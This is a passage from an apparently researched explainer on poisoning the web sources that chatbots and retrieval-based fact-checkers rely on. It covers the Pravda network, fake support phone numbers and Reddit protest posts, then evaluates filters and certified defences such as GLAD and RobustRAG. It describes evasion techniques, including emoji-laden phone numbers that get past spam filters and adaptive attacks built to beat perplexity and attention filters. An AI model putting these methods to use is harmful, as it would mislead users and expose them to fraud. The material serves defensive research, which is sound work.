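Their main argument is that successful seeding should produce links to the network on all kinds of questions, but the links appeared only on narrow ones. They also point out that the network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media cover the same events. If its operators were trying to exploit data voids, we would expect them to concentrate on obscure stories.

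The audit is good evidence that the network has little influence on well-covered subjects. It is much weaker evidence against seeding, because a seeding campaign would also succeed mainly where it had little competition, which is the pattern the audit found. Thomas Germain's hot-dog post, for example, was certainly deliberate, and it worked because of a data void.

The network also doesn't need to look for voids. If it publishes 10,000 articles a day, some will cover subjects that nobody else does, and an invented story creates a new void. Hardly anyone would ask whether the Pentagon has 13 laboratories in Armenia unless somebody had claimed it, and at first the only pages on the subject would be the ones making the claim. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial and that they can't entirely rule out a campaign aimed at voids.

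A second problem is that links show only what a chatbot retrieved. Alyukov and colleagues describe grooming mainly as getting false text into training data, and a model that learned a falsehood in training could repeat it without citing anything. Gemini never linked to a Pravda site, yet it supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which works out to 14 of the 21 such answers in the whole audit.

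Those 14 answers could reflect training on the network's articles, training on other websites that repeated them, or plain guessing. Gemini's inconsistency gives some reason to suspect guessing. When asked the same question again, it changed its position on the false claim 17% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots, and a model that had firmly learned a falsehood would probably repeat it more consistently. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely to be the main cause, because they saw no made-up web addresses and several chatbots supported the same false claims. But the questions required a yes or no answer, so two chatbots could easily make the same wrong guess.

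The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. A developer can block the network's sites, which would have removed all 34 links in this audit, but if the problem is thin coverage, other unreliable pages may replace them. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill gaps in coverage, and that they warn users, and any chatbot using their results, when a search topic has such a gap.

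### The network's links in Wikipedia

Blocking the network's sites also wouldn't help if a trusted source had already repeated their claims. DFRLab and CheckFirst searched Wikipedia through its API and found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 pages in 44 language editions. Nearly four fifths of the links were in the Russian edition, which had 922, and the Ukrainian edition, which had 580. English Wikipedia had 133, and French had 28.

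A program that checks Wikipedia's citations could easily accept such a statement, since the cited page may well contain the claim made in the article. Comparing hashes would not detect the problem either, because the page, unlike the one behind a usurped citation, has not changed since the editor chose it.

The link counts don't support conclusions as strong as those of DFRLab, which interprets the links as part of a strategy to shape the historical record, or CheckFirst, which says the network "succeeds" at polluting Wikipedia. Most of the links go to crimea-news.com, and on Russian Wikipedia they mainly support biographies, chronologies and coverage of regional politics. An editor looking for a source on a regional election may simply have found one on a local news site.

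The Ukrainian pages fit the theory even less well. Many of them call the war an invasion and use the network's articles to document Russian casualties and the losses of particular units. A pro-Kremlin campaign is unlikely to have added such material. The number of new links rose sharply after February 2022, but editors were presumably also writing much more about the war. Neither investigation reports who added the links or how many of the statements they support are false. Both describe Wikipedia as it was in March 2025 and don't track what editors did with the links afterwards.

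Counting links to Pravda sites can mislead, as DFRLab's data from X shows. Users of X can attach explanatory notes to posts, and 153 of these notes linked to Pravda sites, most of them to expose a false story. About 25 dealt with fabricated videos claiming that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood actors, and some pointed out that a video had misspelled Jean-Claude Van Damme's name.

DFRLab and CheckFirst also asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about material from the network, and none warned that it came from an influence operation. This was a quick test with no published error rate. In another case, an analyst asked ChatGPT about a transgender statistic and got a link to news-pravda.com. Her question had no obvious connection to Ukraine, so the network may reach somewhat further than the 13 questions in the later audit suggest, but this is a single example.

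### False phone numbers

Some people plant false text to make money. In September 2026, the firm Vigilance Security reported a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery, in which scammers publish false customer-service phone numbers for chatbots to find. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, the researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz found attacks using the names of 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Citi.

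The scammers post on forums, social networks and review sites, and also on university and government websites, where a page benefits from the site's reputation. They put emojis and unusual characters into the phone numbers, which helps the posts get past spam filters while keeping the numbers readable to AI systems. The researchers say thousands of new posts appear every day. When a website removes one, search engines and chatbots may still be able to find an archived copy.

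According to IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*, Simon told the security publication Dark Reading that the scammers deliberately combine respected sites with forums and reviews. A chatbot that checks whether different kinds of source agree would then find that they do, although all of those pages come from the same scammers.

Phone numbers are a good target for other reasons too. Millions of pages discuss a famous company, but few give its support number, and some companies make the number hard to find. A data void can therefore exist on one detail of a well-known subject. Nothing else the chatbot has learned about Lufthansa would make a wrong number look implausible. Scammers profit even if the trick rarely works, because each caller may hand over card details.

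The 374 brands are those whose names appeared in planted text, not necessarily those for which chatbots gave out false numbers. IlSoftware.it also points out that the figure comes from the security firm itself, not an independent count. Security firms have a commercial interest in discovering new threats, which doesn't make the finding false but is a reason to want someone else to repeat the work.

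OpenAI closed the researchers' report because it couldn't reproduce the results, and Google said that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its programme that rewards reports of security flaws. OpenAI's objection is reasonable, since a saved answer shows only that something happened once. But chatbots' answers vary from run to run, so failing to reproduce one doesn't prove that users are safe. A better test would repeat the same questions many times and report the share of answers that contain a false number.

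The evidence of harm is patchy, and nobody knows how many people have lost money. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the researchers called some of the numbers, and the people who answered offered help with a booking or bank account before steering the conversation towards card details. Globes describes call centres that do provide the service but charge far more than the official price. IlSoftware.it relays reports of stolen payment information.

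Other investigators have found similar scams, which makes the general danger more believable even if Vigilance Security's figures turn out to be wrong. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* found false support phone numbers in searches about Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. Some targeted people trying to report an earlier fraud. Gizmodo reported that another security company, Aurascape, found false numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Aurascape also warned that it was a matter of time before more of the poisoned sources "leak into the final answer", which suggests that some of the sources it found hadn't yet done so.

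Tech Edition (2025) describes the clearest individual case. A customer named Rivlin found a cruise line's supposed number in Google's AI results, called it, and gave his card details to a scammer. He realised what had happened just in time to avoid a loss. An AI Overview for Southwest Airlines also showed a false number, and the scammers behind it allegedly tried to charge callers hundreds of dollars to correct a misspelled name on a ticket.

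### Falsehoods posted in protest

Other people plant falsehoods because they object to AI companies collecting their writing. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI, which started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after the vice president bit him. Users who then asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead got an AI summary with the same false cause and date of death. The error appears to have been corrected since.

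One of the posts gave the vice president's age as 205 and cited an article written in red crayon. Almost any human reader would have recognised it as a joke. The summary included the name, date and cause of death but left out everything that gave the joke away, so users saw a plain statement of fact.

The false story succeeded even though Trump gets more coverage than almost anyone. Journalists don't publish articles saying that he hasn't died of rabies, so a search for his death is likely to favour pages that say he has. A careful checker could still have rejected the story, because the death of a sitting president would be on every front page.

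Reddit told AdNews that it hadn't acted against the community because its posts are clearly satire. That rule is sensible for a site with human readers, but software that may not recognise satire can still read the posts. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, compares the group's methods to how brands try to get chatbots to mention their products.

### Motives and frequency

The cases with the most planted text don't have the best evidence of harm. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes one campaign in the table, in which a fake American think tank's website published more than half a million words in nine days.

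| Case | Planted text | Retrieved or cited | Answer changed | Person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | 3.6 million articles in a year | 34 of 416 answers | 4 answers used its pages to support a false claim | None reported |
| Network's links in Wikipedia | 1,907 links, motive unclear | Not tested | Not tested | None reported |
| Fake think tank | Over 500,000 words | None reported | None reported | None reported |
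| Dark Sourcery | Tens of thousands of pages | Yes, according to the firm | Yes, but with no error rate | Reports of stolen card details |
| False cruise-line number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Card details given, loss avoided |
| Trump and rabies | Reddit posts | Yes | Yes, temporarily | None reported |

Even the four Pravda answers don't prove that the network changed the verdict. To show that, researchers would need to ask the same question with the network's pages removed from the search results. This is easy in a laboratory, but outsiders can't do it with a commercial chatbot.

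A page's text rarely reveals its author's motive either. The same article could have been published to influence an AI system, attract visitors from search engines, avoid sanctions or impress a sponsor. What people say about their aims and who pays them are better evidence. The Reddit community states its aim openly, and calling a scammer's phone number reveals the scam.

Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, found that an advertising firm had created the fake think tank's site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. *The Guardian* described the project as an effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The payments are stronger evidence of a deliberate campaign than the number of articles, but neither shows that any chatbot's answers changed.

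How often such cases occur is even harder to establish, because researchers choose the questions in an audit. In the later Pravda audit, 34 of the 320 answers to the ten narrower questions linked to the network. If a share $s$ of real users' questions resembled those ten and no others produced a link, the share of all answers with a link would be

$$s\times\frac{34}{320}\approx 0.106\,s.$$

If one real question in 1,000 were like that, about one answer in 9,400 would contain a link, compared with about one in 940,000 if only one question in 100,000 were. The audit is compatible with both, and $s$ probably rises whenever one of the network's stories goes viral. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on what people ask, which would allow a much better estimate.

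News reports can't fill the gap, because people mostly notice falsehoods that are absurd or cost them money. Someone told that the president had died of rabies would probably check, but they would have little reason to check a small company's founding date, so nobody would count that error.

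## Experiments with filters and source ratings

An operator usually can't tell which pages an attacker has written, so most defences look for warning signs in search results. These signs can come from a passage's wording, how much it differs from the other passages, the model's internal activity while processing it, a second model's assessment, or the site's reputation.

Results depend heavily on whether the attacker knew about the defence. A filter that stops earlier attacks may fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker writes passages to get past that filter. Researchers have tested only a few of the defences in this section against adaptive attacks.

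### Odd wording

Some attacks swap individual words to raise a passage's similarity score, with little regard for sense. Wu and colleagues give the example "The vaccine is sane and effective accord to the FAD." A filter can catch such text by its perplexity. For a passage of $n$ words,

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $P$ is the probability that a language model gives each word after reading the ones before it. If every word has a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30, and if every word has a probability of 1/800, it is 800. The filter discards any passage above a threshold.

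In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) found that genuine Wikipedia passages had an average perplexity of 28.4 and set the filter's threshold at 50, which about 95% of them pass. The filter caught 94.2% of the passages from Joint-GCG, an earlier attack that picks words by calculation. Qian then designed an attack to get past the filter. A program changes a genuine passage a few words at a time so that the retriever will still find it after a sentence is added, and rejects any change that pushes the perplexity over 50. A language model then adds a sentence that gives the false answer in the style of the passage. The filter caught only 8.7% of these passages.

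This disguise lowered the attack's success rate only slightly. With one false document per question, Joint-GCG got Llama 2 to endorse the false answer 62.8% of the time, and Qian's attack did so 57.5% of the time. When Qian lowered the attack's own limit from 50 to 30, it still succeeded 49.2% of the time. A filter that strict would throw out a large share of genuine passages. Ten human annotators weren't much help either, rating 22 of 150 disguised documents as suspicious, along with 11 of 150 genuine ones.

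A language model writes the whole of each ADMIT passage, so the text doesn't need to be disguised to pass a perplexity filter. Wu and colleagues mixed 100 of these passages with 900 genuine ones for each dataset and compared their perplexities. If you picked one false and one genuine passage at random, the false one had the higher perplexity only 23% of the time, so the false passages usually read more smoothly. A filter that discarded low-perplexity text instead would catch more of them, but it would also remove well-edited genuine text, and an attacker could get around it by adding a few clumsy phrases. The 23% figure is a little uncertain because the paper names the tokenizer, which only splits text into units, but not the model that supplied the probabilities.

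No single phrase identifies these passages either. For the claim that KFC has no store in Kentucky, Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented a confession by the company that its Kentucky restaurants were film sets, while GPT-4o invented a state regulation that had closed them. FakeWatch, a classifier trained on real and fake news, labelled nearly all of ADMIT's passages as real. This result covers only one classifier, which Wu and colleagues didn't retrain for the task. They also didn't tailor ADMIT to evade FakeWatch, the perplexity filter or any other defence they tested.

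### Distance from the other passages

A false passage can read well and still stand out from the passages retrieved with it. Qazi and colleagues compared three filters that look for such differences. TrustRAG sorts the passages' vectors into two groups and discards the smaller one, assuming that false passages are a minority. RAGDefender groups passages by vocabulary, treats the densest group as suspect and uses the vectors to remove the most isolated passages. Their own filter, GLAD, combines vectors and vocabulary in one score and keeps the 10 least suspicious of the top 20 passages.

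GLAD's reasoning is that genuine passages about a claim cover much the same ground, while a forgery has to resemble the claim and contradict the evidence. It therefore calculates each passage's coherence, which is its average similarity to the other $k-1$ passages:

$$\text{coh}(e_i)=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i,v_j),\qquad S_{\text{geo}}(e_i)=1-\text{coh}(e_i).$$

For vocabulary, GLAD represents each passage by the TF-IDF weights of its words and two-word phrases, sorts the passages into three clusters and treats the largest as the legitimate one. The lexical isolation score is

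$$S_{\text{lex}}(e_i)=0.6\,d(e_i,c^*)+0.4\Big(1-\frac{|C(e_i)|}{k}\Big),$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance (one minus the similarity) from the centre $c^*$ of the largest cluster, and $|C(e_i)|$ is the size of the passage's own cluster. A passage scores high if its vocabulary is unusual or few others share its cluster. GLAD rescales both scores so that the lowest in the set becomes 0 and the highest 1, then adds half of each.

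Suppose a search about when the Orrin Bridge opened returns five passages, and the filter keeps three. The similarities and distances behind this table are invented.

| Passage | Coherence | $S_{\text{geo}}$, rescaled | $S_{\text{lex}}$ | $S_{\text{lex}}$, rescaled | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Orrin Bridge carries two lanes of traffic. | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The Orrin Bridge is 210 metres long. | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
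| The Orrin Bridge closed for repairs in 1978. | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Orrin's new river crossing took its first cars on 4 May 1931. | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Forgery: County auditors found no crossing at Orrin before 1934. | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The forgery's similarities to the other four passages are 0.60, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.60. Their average, 0.58, is the lowest coherence in the set, so the forgery's rescaled geometric score is 1. Its distance from the main cluster is 0.70 and it is alone in its own cluster, so its lexical score is $0.6\times0.70+0.4\times(1-\tfrac15)=0.74$, or 0.87 after rescaling. The average of the two rescaled scores is 0.93, the highest suspicion in the set.

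GLAD removes the forgery, but it also removes the only passage with the correct date. The verifier is left with three passages about lanes, length and repairs, so it should answer "not enough information" instead of giving the right verdict. A forgery that began "The Orrin Bridge opened in 1934" would share more words with the main cluster and might well have survived the filter.

### Catching poison and recovering accuracy

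Qazi and colleagues measured recovery separately from detection, as the share of the lost F1 score that a filter restores:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{F1_{\text{filtered}}-F1_{\text{poisoned}}}{F1_{\text{clean}}-F1_{\text{poisoned}}}.$$

On LIAR-RAW with the Qwen retriever, poisoning lowered F1 from 0.266 to 0.133, and GLAD raised it to 0.239, a recovery of 80% of the loss. Each cell in the table gives the share of false sentences removed, followed by the recovery.

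| Dataset and retriever | TrustRAG | RAGDefender | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 55%, 47% | 35%, 8% | 72%, 73% |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 54%, 70% | 38%, 3% | 70%, 80% |
| RAWFC, Nomic | 68%, 71% | 27%, −34% | 85%, 139% |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 72%, 73% | 29%, 0% | 86%, 72% |

The LIAR-RAW rows are more informative, because poisoning reduced performance so little on RAWFC that normal variation between runs can produce a recovery of 139% or −34%. The false sentences were only in the training evidence, so the results measure how well a filter cleans that evidence, not how well it protects a finished fact-checker from a forged page.

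The set-up cuts 20 passages to 10, so discarding passages at random would remove about half of the false ones. TrustRAG's detection rate was little better than that on LIAR-RAW, and RAGDefender's was worse everywhere.

According to Qazi and colleagues, RAGDefender's designers had reported 94% accuracy, but against passages optimised by calculation. Accuracy normally also counts genuine passages kept, so the 94% and the later 27% to 38% aren't directly comparable. RAGDefender still clearly did badly. It relies on forgeries forming a dense group, but Qazi and colleagues had a language model attack each claim from five different angles, which probably made the false sentences less alike.

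Detection and recovery differ partly because filters also remove genuine evidence. Suppose 7 of the 20 passages are false and GLAD catches 70% of them, or about 5. To keep only 10 passages, it must also discard 5 of the 13 genuine ones, and 2 false passages remain. Recovery can depend as much on which genuine passages it discards as on how many false ones it catches. On LIAR-RAW with Qwen, GLAD's geometric score alone removed slightly more false sentences than TrustRAG did (57% against 54%) but recovered much less of the lost F1 (54% against 70%).

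Used alone, the lexical score was harmful, removing only 17% to 27% of the false sentences, which is worse than chance. But adding it to the geometric score raised detection from 57–78% to 70–86%. It is unclear why it helped so much.

Without poisoning, GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012, so Qazi and colleagues suggest that operators could leave it on permanently. But an average can hide cases where this would do harm. Suppose ten pages repeat Wikipedia's wrong age for Lúcio Costa and one reproduces his birth record. A filter that measures agreement would treat the birth record as suspect because it disagrees with the other pages, just as it would a forgery. Early reports and corrections of widely copied errors have the same problem.

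The attacker in these tests didn't know about any of the three filters, and one model, Gemma 3, wrote all the false sentences. Qazi and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew about GLAD could borrow vocabulary from the genuine passages. They say the most pressing next step is to test against such an attacker.

### Signals inside the model

Some filters examine how the passages affect the model instead of comparing them with one another. As a language model writes each word of an answer, it gives every word of its input an attention weight, which helps determine how much that word contributes. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Through the Stealth Lens* that a lone false passage must receive unusually high attention to outweigh the others. Their filter adds up each passage's attention weights across the answer and converts the totals to percentages.

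With ten passages, an even spread would give each one 10%. If one passage gets 28% and the other nine get 8% each, the variance is

$$\frac{(28-10)^2+9\times(8-10)^2}{10}=36.$$

This variance is above the threshold of 26.2, which the researchers set using genuine search results, so the filter removes the passage with the highest share. If that passage's share had been only 22%, the variance would have been 16 and the filter would have kept it.

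In one test, Choudhary and colleagues put a single PoisonedRAG passage among ten search results for questions about recent news. Across five models, the attack succeeded on 17% to 29% of questions without the filter and on 6% to 9% with it. GPT-4o's attention weights aren't public, so they calculated attention weights with a smaller open model, Mistral 7B. When there was no attack, the filter lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points for four of the models and raised it by 1 point for the fifth. The filter could remove at most one passage, which matched the number of false ones, but a real operator wouldn't know that number.

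Choudhary and colleagues tested their filter against an attacker who knew about it. The attacker searched for wording that would produce the false answer without concentrating the model's attention on one passage, and succeeded up to 35% of the time. This figure is rough because the test used only 20 questions per dataset. The attacker needed access to the model's internal workings, the exact genuine passages and up to about three hours of computing per question. Such an attack would be impractical on a large scale but perhaps worthwhile for one valuable target.

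The filter can also remove a correct passage when few others support it. If only one passage says when the bridge opened, a model that answers "1931" will attend most to that passage. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that at least two genuine passages support the right answer, and acknowledge that the filter may discard correct evidence when there are fewer.

In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) detected poisoned answers from a model's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates as it processes text. They recorded activations while models gave correct answers from accurate passages and false answers from poisoned ones, then trained a small network to tell the two apart. To check a new answer, the network finds the most similar of 100 labelled examples and copies its label. Across five models and three sets of questions, it caught 97% to 99.9% of the poisoned answers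 and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of the correct ones.

When poisoning is rare, most of a detector's warnings can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is poisoned, and the detector catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 answers, it would flag 98 poisoned ones and 999 clean ones, so more than nine in ten warnings would be false.

RevPRAG can detect a poisoned answer but can't identify the correct one. It requires access to more than the model's text output, which a company has if it runs its own model. Tan and colleagues tested it on models with at most 13 billion parameters and didn't test it against an attacker who knew about the detector.

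### A second opinion

An operator can also ask a model to compare the passages before it reaches a verdict. Wu and colleagues tested three versions of this with GPT-4o when five of the ten retrieved passages came from ADMIT. In the first, the model judged each passage separately and the most common verdict was used. In the second, it judged three groups of similar passages, and the most common verdict was again used. In the third, it wrote a passage from memory, sorted it and the retrieved passages into groups, and chose the verdict of the group it was most confident in. The table gives ADMIT's success rates.

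| Dataset | No defence | Passages vote | Groups vote | Most confident group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 63% | 93% | 54% | 33% |
| HealthVer | 59% | 78% | 43% | 47% |
| SciFact | 82% | 98% | 52% | 62% |
| Climate-FEVER | 67% | 87% | 48% | 43% |

Choosing the verdict by a vote across passages made the attack more successful. All five false passages supported the same verdict, while some of the genuine ones probably didn't settle the claim, so the false verdict won. Voting protects a checker only under conditions this test didn't meet. Drawing on GPT-4o's memory helped most on FEVER, perhaps because its training had covered many of those facts, but a third of the attacks there still succeeded.

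Wu and colleagues also tested agents that search, consider what they have found and decide what to do next. ADMIT succeeded 37% to 65% of the time with one false passage per claim, depending on the dataset, and 88% to 94% of the time with five. The researchers noticed that the agents tended to settle on a definite answer even when the evidence conflicted, and extra steps don't protect an agent that uses them this way.

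Rerankers provide a second check that takes less computation. A reranker scores each passage against the question and reorders the search results. In Qian's tests, a small one lowered the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 46.8%, and combining it with keyword retrieval lowered the rate to 41.5%. When the attacker optimised for these defences, the rates rose to 51.2% for the reranker alone and 44.1% for the combination, though each document took about three times as long to write. Larger rerankers kept more false documents out of the top ten, but Qian didn't test them against an attacker who knew about them. Rerankers of any size score passages for relevance, not truth, so a well-made forgery can still rank highly.

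### Adding genuine text

Qian cites RSB, a benchmark that tested 13 attacks against 7 defences, in which larger corpora weakened attacks. Qian got the same result. When the corpus grew from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the false document reached the top ten for 74.2% of questions, down from 86.4%. The attack's success rate fell further, from 59.8% to 41.5%, probably because the false document had to compete with better evidence even when it was retrieved.

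Enlarging the corpus this much gave little protection. The poisoning rate fell about 200-fold, but the attack's success rate fell by less than a third. A random sample of Wikipedia adds competing passages for popular questions but few for questions that fall in a data void. Qian also concludes that a larger corpus isn't enough by itself.

### Rating the source

The signals discussed so far all come from text the attacker writes or from a model's reaction to that text. A source rating adds information from outside the text, such as a site's record of accuracy or whether it corrects mistakes. A checker can use ratings to exclude low-rated sites, give their passages less weight or require a second source.

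Source ratings could expose many of ADMIT's passages. One begins "Reuters (2024)", and another is presented as a World Health Organization press release and mentions a page on the organisation's website. A checker could compare the stated source with the address each passage came from, which Wu and colleagues' tests didn't include.

The rating has to apply to that address, not to the name on the page, because the attacker chooses the name. Gemini Deep Research preferred prestigious institutions that Zhu and colleagues had invented, and that preference gave no such protection.

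Someone also has to assign the ratings. Professional reviewers can examine a site's ownership and corrections, but they can't review every local newspaper or work in every language. Volunteers can rate more sites, but an attacker can join them. A program that counts links can rate the whole web, but people can create links in bulk. Whoever assigns the ratings also has to decide how to rate government media and partisan outlets, which may be reliable on some subjects and not on others.

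Ratings can also go out of date, as the index listings of hijacked journals did. A checker that excludes all unrated sites may lose the only trustworthy page about a small town.

Open editing defeats ratings more directly. Suppose a university's website has 100,000 pages and scammers add 20 with a false phone number for an airline. The site is 99.98% genuine and deserves a high rating. But if no other page on the site mentions the airline, everything a checker finds there about the airline's phone number is false. The rating doesn't help because it describes an average page, and the attacker chooses which page the checker will read. The scammers in the Dark Sourcery campaign did much the same when they posted on university and government websites.

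A more careful system would rate parts of a site separately, so that a comment on a university forum didn't get the same rating as the university's research. On Wikipedia, it could prefer reviewed versions or give less weight to sentences recently added by new accounts. An attacker who knew about the second rule could wait for the sentence to age, and the rule would also make the checker slower to accept genuine news.

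## Proofs: what can be guaranteed when some sources are false

Unlike tests of a filter, a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, because it establishes a limit on what any attacker could achieve, including one who knows exactly how the system works. One such guarantee, certified robustness, means that the answer can't change as long as no more than a stated number of the retrieved passages are poisoned.

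### Reading each passage alone

Ordinary RAG puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a forged passage can change how the model reads the genuine ones. The CorruptRAG attack does this with a passage that says the correct answer is out of date. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) prevents this with a method called isolate-then-aggregate. In its system, RobustRAG, the model answers the question from each passage alone, and a program then combines the answers. A forged passage can control the answer based on it but can't affect the answers based on other passages.

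For a fact-checker with a fixed list of verdicts, the program can simply take a vote. Suppose $k$ passages give the leading verdict $a$ votes and the runner-up $b$. An attacker who replaces one passage can at most take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which cuts the margin by 2. After $m$ replacements, the new counts satisfy

$$a'-b'\ \geq\ (a-b)-2m,$$

so the leader is certain to win if $a-b>2m$. Any other verdict started with no more votes than the runner-up, so it can't win either.

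With ten passages and a vote of 7 to 3, the margin is 4. Replacing one passage can narrow the vote only to 6 to 4, so the verdict stands. Replacing two can produce a 5 to 5 tie, so there is no guarantee for $m=2$.

Many passages don't settle the claim, and a model reading one of them should abstain. The rule stays the same, but abstentions leave fewer votes to build a margin. If three passages support a claim and seven abstain, the margin is 3, and one replacement can only reduce the vote to 2–1. If two support it and eight abstain, one replacement can produce a 1–1 tie, even though both original votes agreed. The program has to leave abstentions out of the count. If it treated them as votes for "not enough information", seven irrelevant passages would outvote three that settle the claim.

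An operator sees only the votes cast after any attack, but can still apply the rule to them. The passages that arrived differ in at most $m$ places from those that would have arrived without the attack, so if the observed margin exceeds $2m$, both sets have the same winner.

The $2m$ rule covers attackers who can alter a page that already ranks well, for instance by editing a Wikipedia article or buying an expired domain. An attacker who can only publish new pages has less power, because $m$ new pages push out at most the $m$ lowest-ranked passages and leave the top $k-m$ unchanged. Xiang and colleagues show that the leading verdict is then safe if its margin among those $k-m$ passages exceeds $m$. In the 7–3 example with two new pages, the verdict is safe if at least one of the two lowest-ranked passages opposed it, since the remaining vote is then 6–2 or 7–1. If both supported it, the remaining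 vote is 5–3 and the guarantee fails.

Voting cannot protect a checker when half the passages are false. If five of ten are poisoned, the winning verdict would have to lead by more than ten votes, but only ten are cast. This fits the earlier test in which ADMIT supplied five of the ten passages and voting made the attack more successful.

### Combining answers in free text

Voting is harder when answers are sentences, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG handles this in two ways. One extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, discards the rare ones and asks the model to answer the question from the remaining keywords alone. The other builds the answer word by word, adding up the probabilities the model gives each possible next word after reading each passage. Since no probability can exceed 1,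 one passage has limited influence on the total.

In the keyword version's standard settings, when all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword is kept only if it appears in at least two of those answers. If an attacker adds one passage, a word that appears in two or more of the genuine answers is always kept, and a word that appears in none of them is always dropped. The attacker can control only the words that appear in exactly one genuine answer. To certify a question, a program tries every combination of those words and records the worst resulting answer. If there are more than 15 such words, the program reports no guarantee.

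The threshold falls when fewer passages produce an answer, so questions with little coverage get the least protection. With five answers, a word needs to appear only once to meet the threshold, so a forged word gets through.

### What RobustRAG guarantees in practice

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each set and 50 biographies, using ten passages from Google Search. The last column of the table gives the share of questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly and would provably still answer correctly after an attacker added any one passage. For biographies, the figures are quality scores out of 100.

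| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice news questions | 80.4 | 76.4 | 69.6 |
| News questions, short answers | 65.4 | 56.4 | 37.8 |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 58.8 | 54.2 | 37.0 |
| Biographies | 76.6 | 59.4 | 24.0 |

The multiple-choice row is closest to fact-checking, since both tasks have a fixed list of answers. With another model, Mistral 7B, the guarantee covered 71% of these questions when the attacker could add one passage and still more than half when the attacker could add three. It covered 59% when the attacker could alter an existing passage.

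Under real attacks with one false passage, GPT-3.5 with RobustRAG answered about 52% of the short-answer questions correctly, more than the 37% to 38% that the proof guarantees. Either the attacks weren't the worst possible or the guaranteed figure is lower than it needs to be. RobustRAG helped most against passages containing instructions to the model. With those passages, ordinary RAG answered only 10% to 11% correctly. Against a PoisonedRAG passage, ordinary RAG also got about 52% right, though it repeated the false answer more often than RobustRAG did.

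The main drawback is that the method calls the model once per passage, and the keyword version needs another call to write the final answer. Because each call is short, Mistral 7B took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as usual with ten passages. Accuracy without an attack also fell, most of all for biographies, where a few keywords can't include all the detail.

An operator can recover some accuracy by letting the model read passages in small groups. In one test, groups of three eliminated a 7-point loss in accuracy. But ten passages make only four groups, and one forgery can corrupt a whole group, so the guarantee covers fewer questions.

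Isolation also fails on claims that can only be checked by combining several passages. For example, the claim might be that Orrin's railway station is older than its bridge. One passage dates the station to 1908 and another dates the bridge to 1931, but neither settles the claim alone, so the model should abstain on both. A forged page stating that the bridge came first would win the vote 1–0. The supplier question in *DRNOISE* has the same structure, because only the false trade review answers it directly. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into parts that a single passage can answer. Each part would then need its own safe margin, and an attacker could target the part with the smallest margin.

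### The largest set of documents that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this loss by using the separate answers only to choose documents. The model first answers from each document alone, and the system drops any document that yields "I don't know". A smaller model then compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The system looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other and gives that set to the main model, which can combine details from several of them.

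If two sets are equally large, the system chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. For example, if the first and third search results date the bridge to 1931 and the second and fourth date it to 1934, the system keeps the first and third. This tie-break assumes that it is harder for an attacker to get a document to the top of the results than to the bottom.

The guarantee has a short proof if the contradiction detector is perfect. The proof assumes that the genuine documents all agree, that every false document contradicts each genuine one, and that less than half of the documents are false. The genuine documents then form a consistent set containing more than half of the documents. Any consistent set that includes a false document must leave out every genuine one, so it is smaller.

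Real detectors make mistakes, but Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a false document still shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are false and the detector's error rates are low enough. The limit on error rates becomes stricter with more documents. The share of genuine pairs wrongly flagged as contradictory must be below about 6% with eight genuine documents, and below 1.25% with 40. The detector they use scores about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one. Those scores cover more than contradictions, so they aren't directly comparable with these limits, but they don't suggest that the detector would meet the stricter one.

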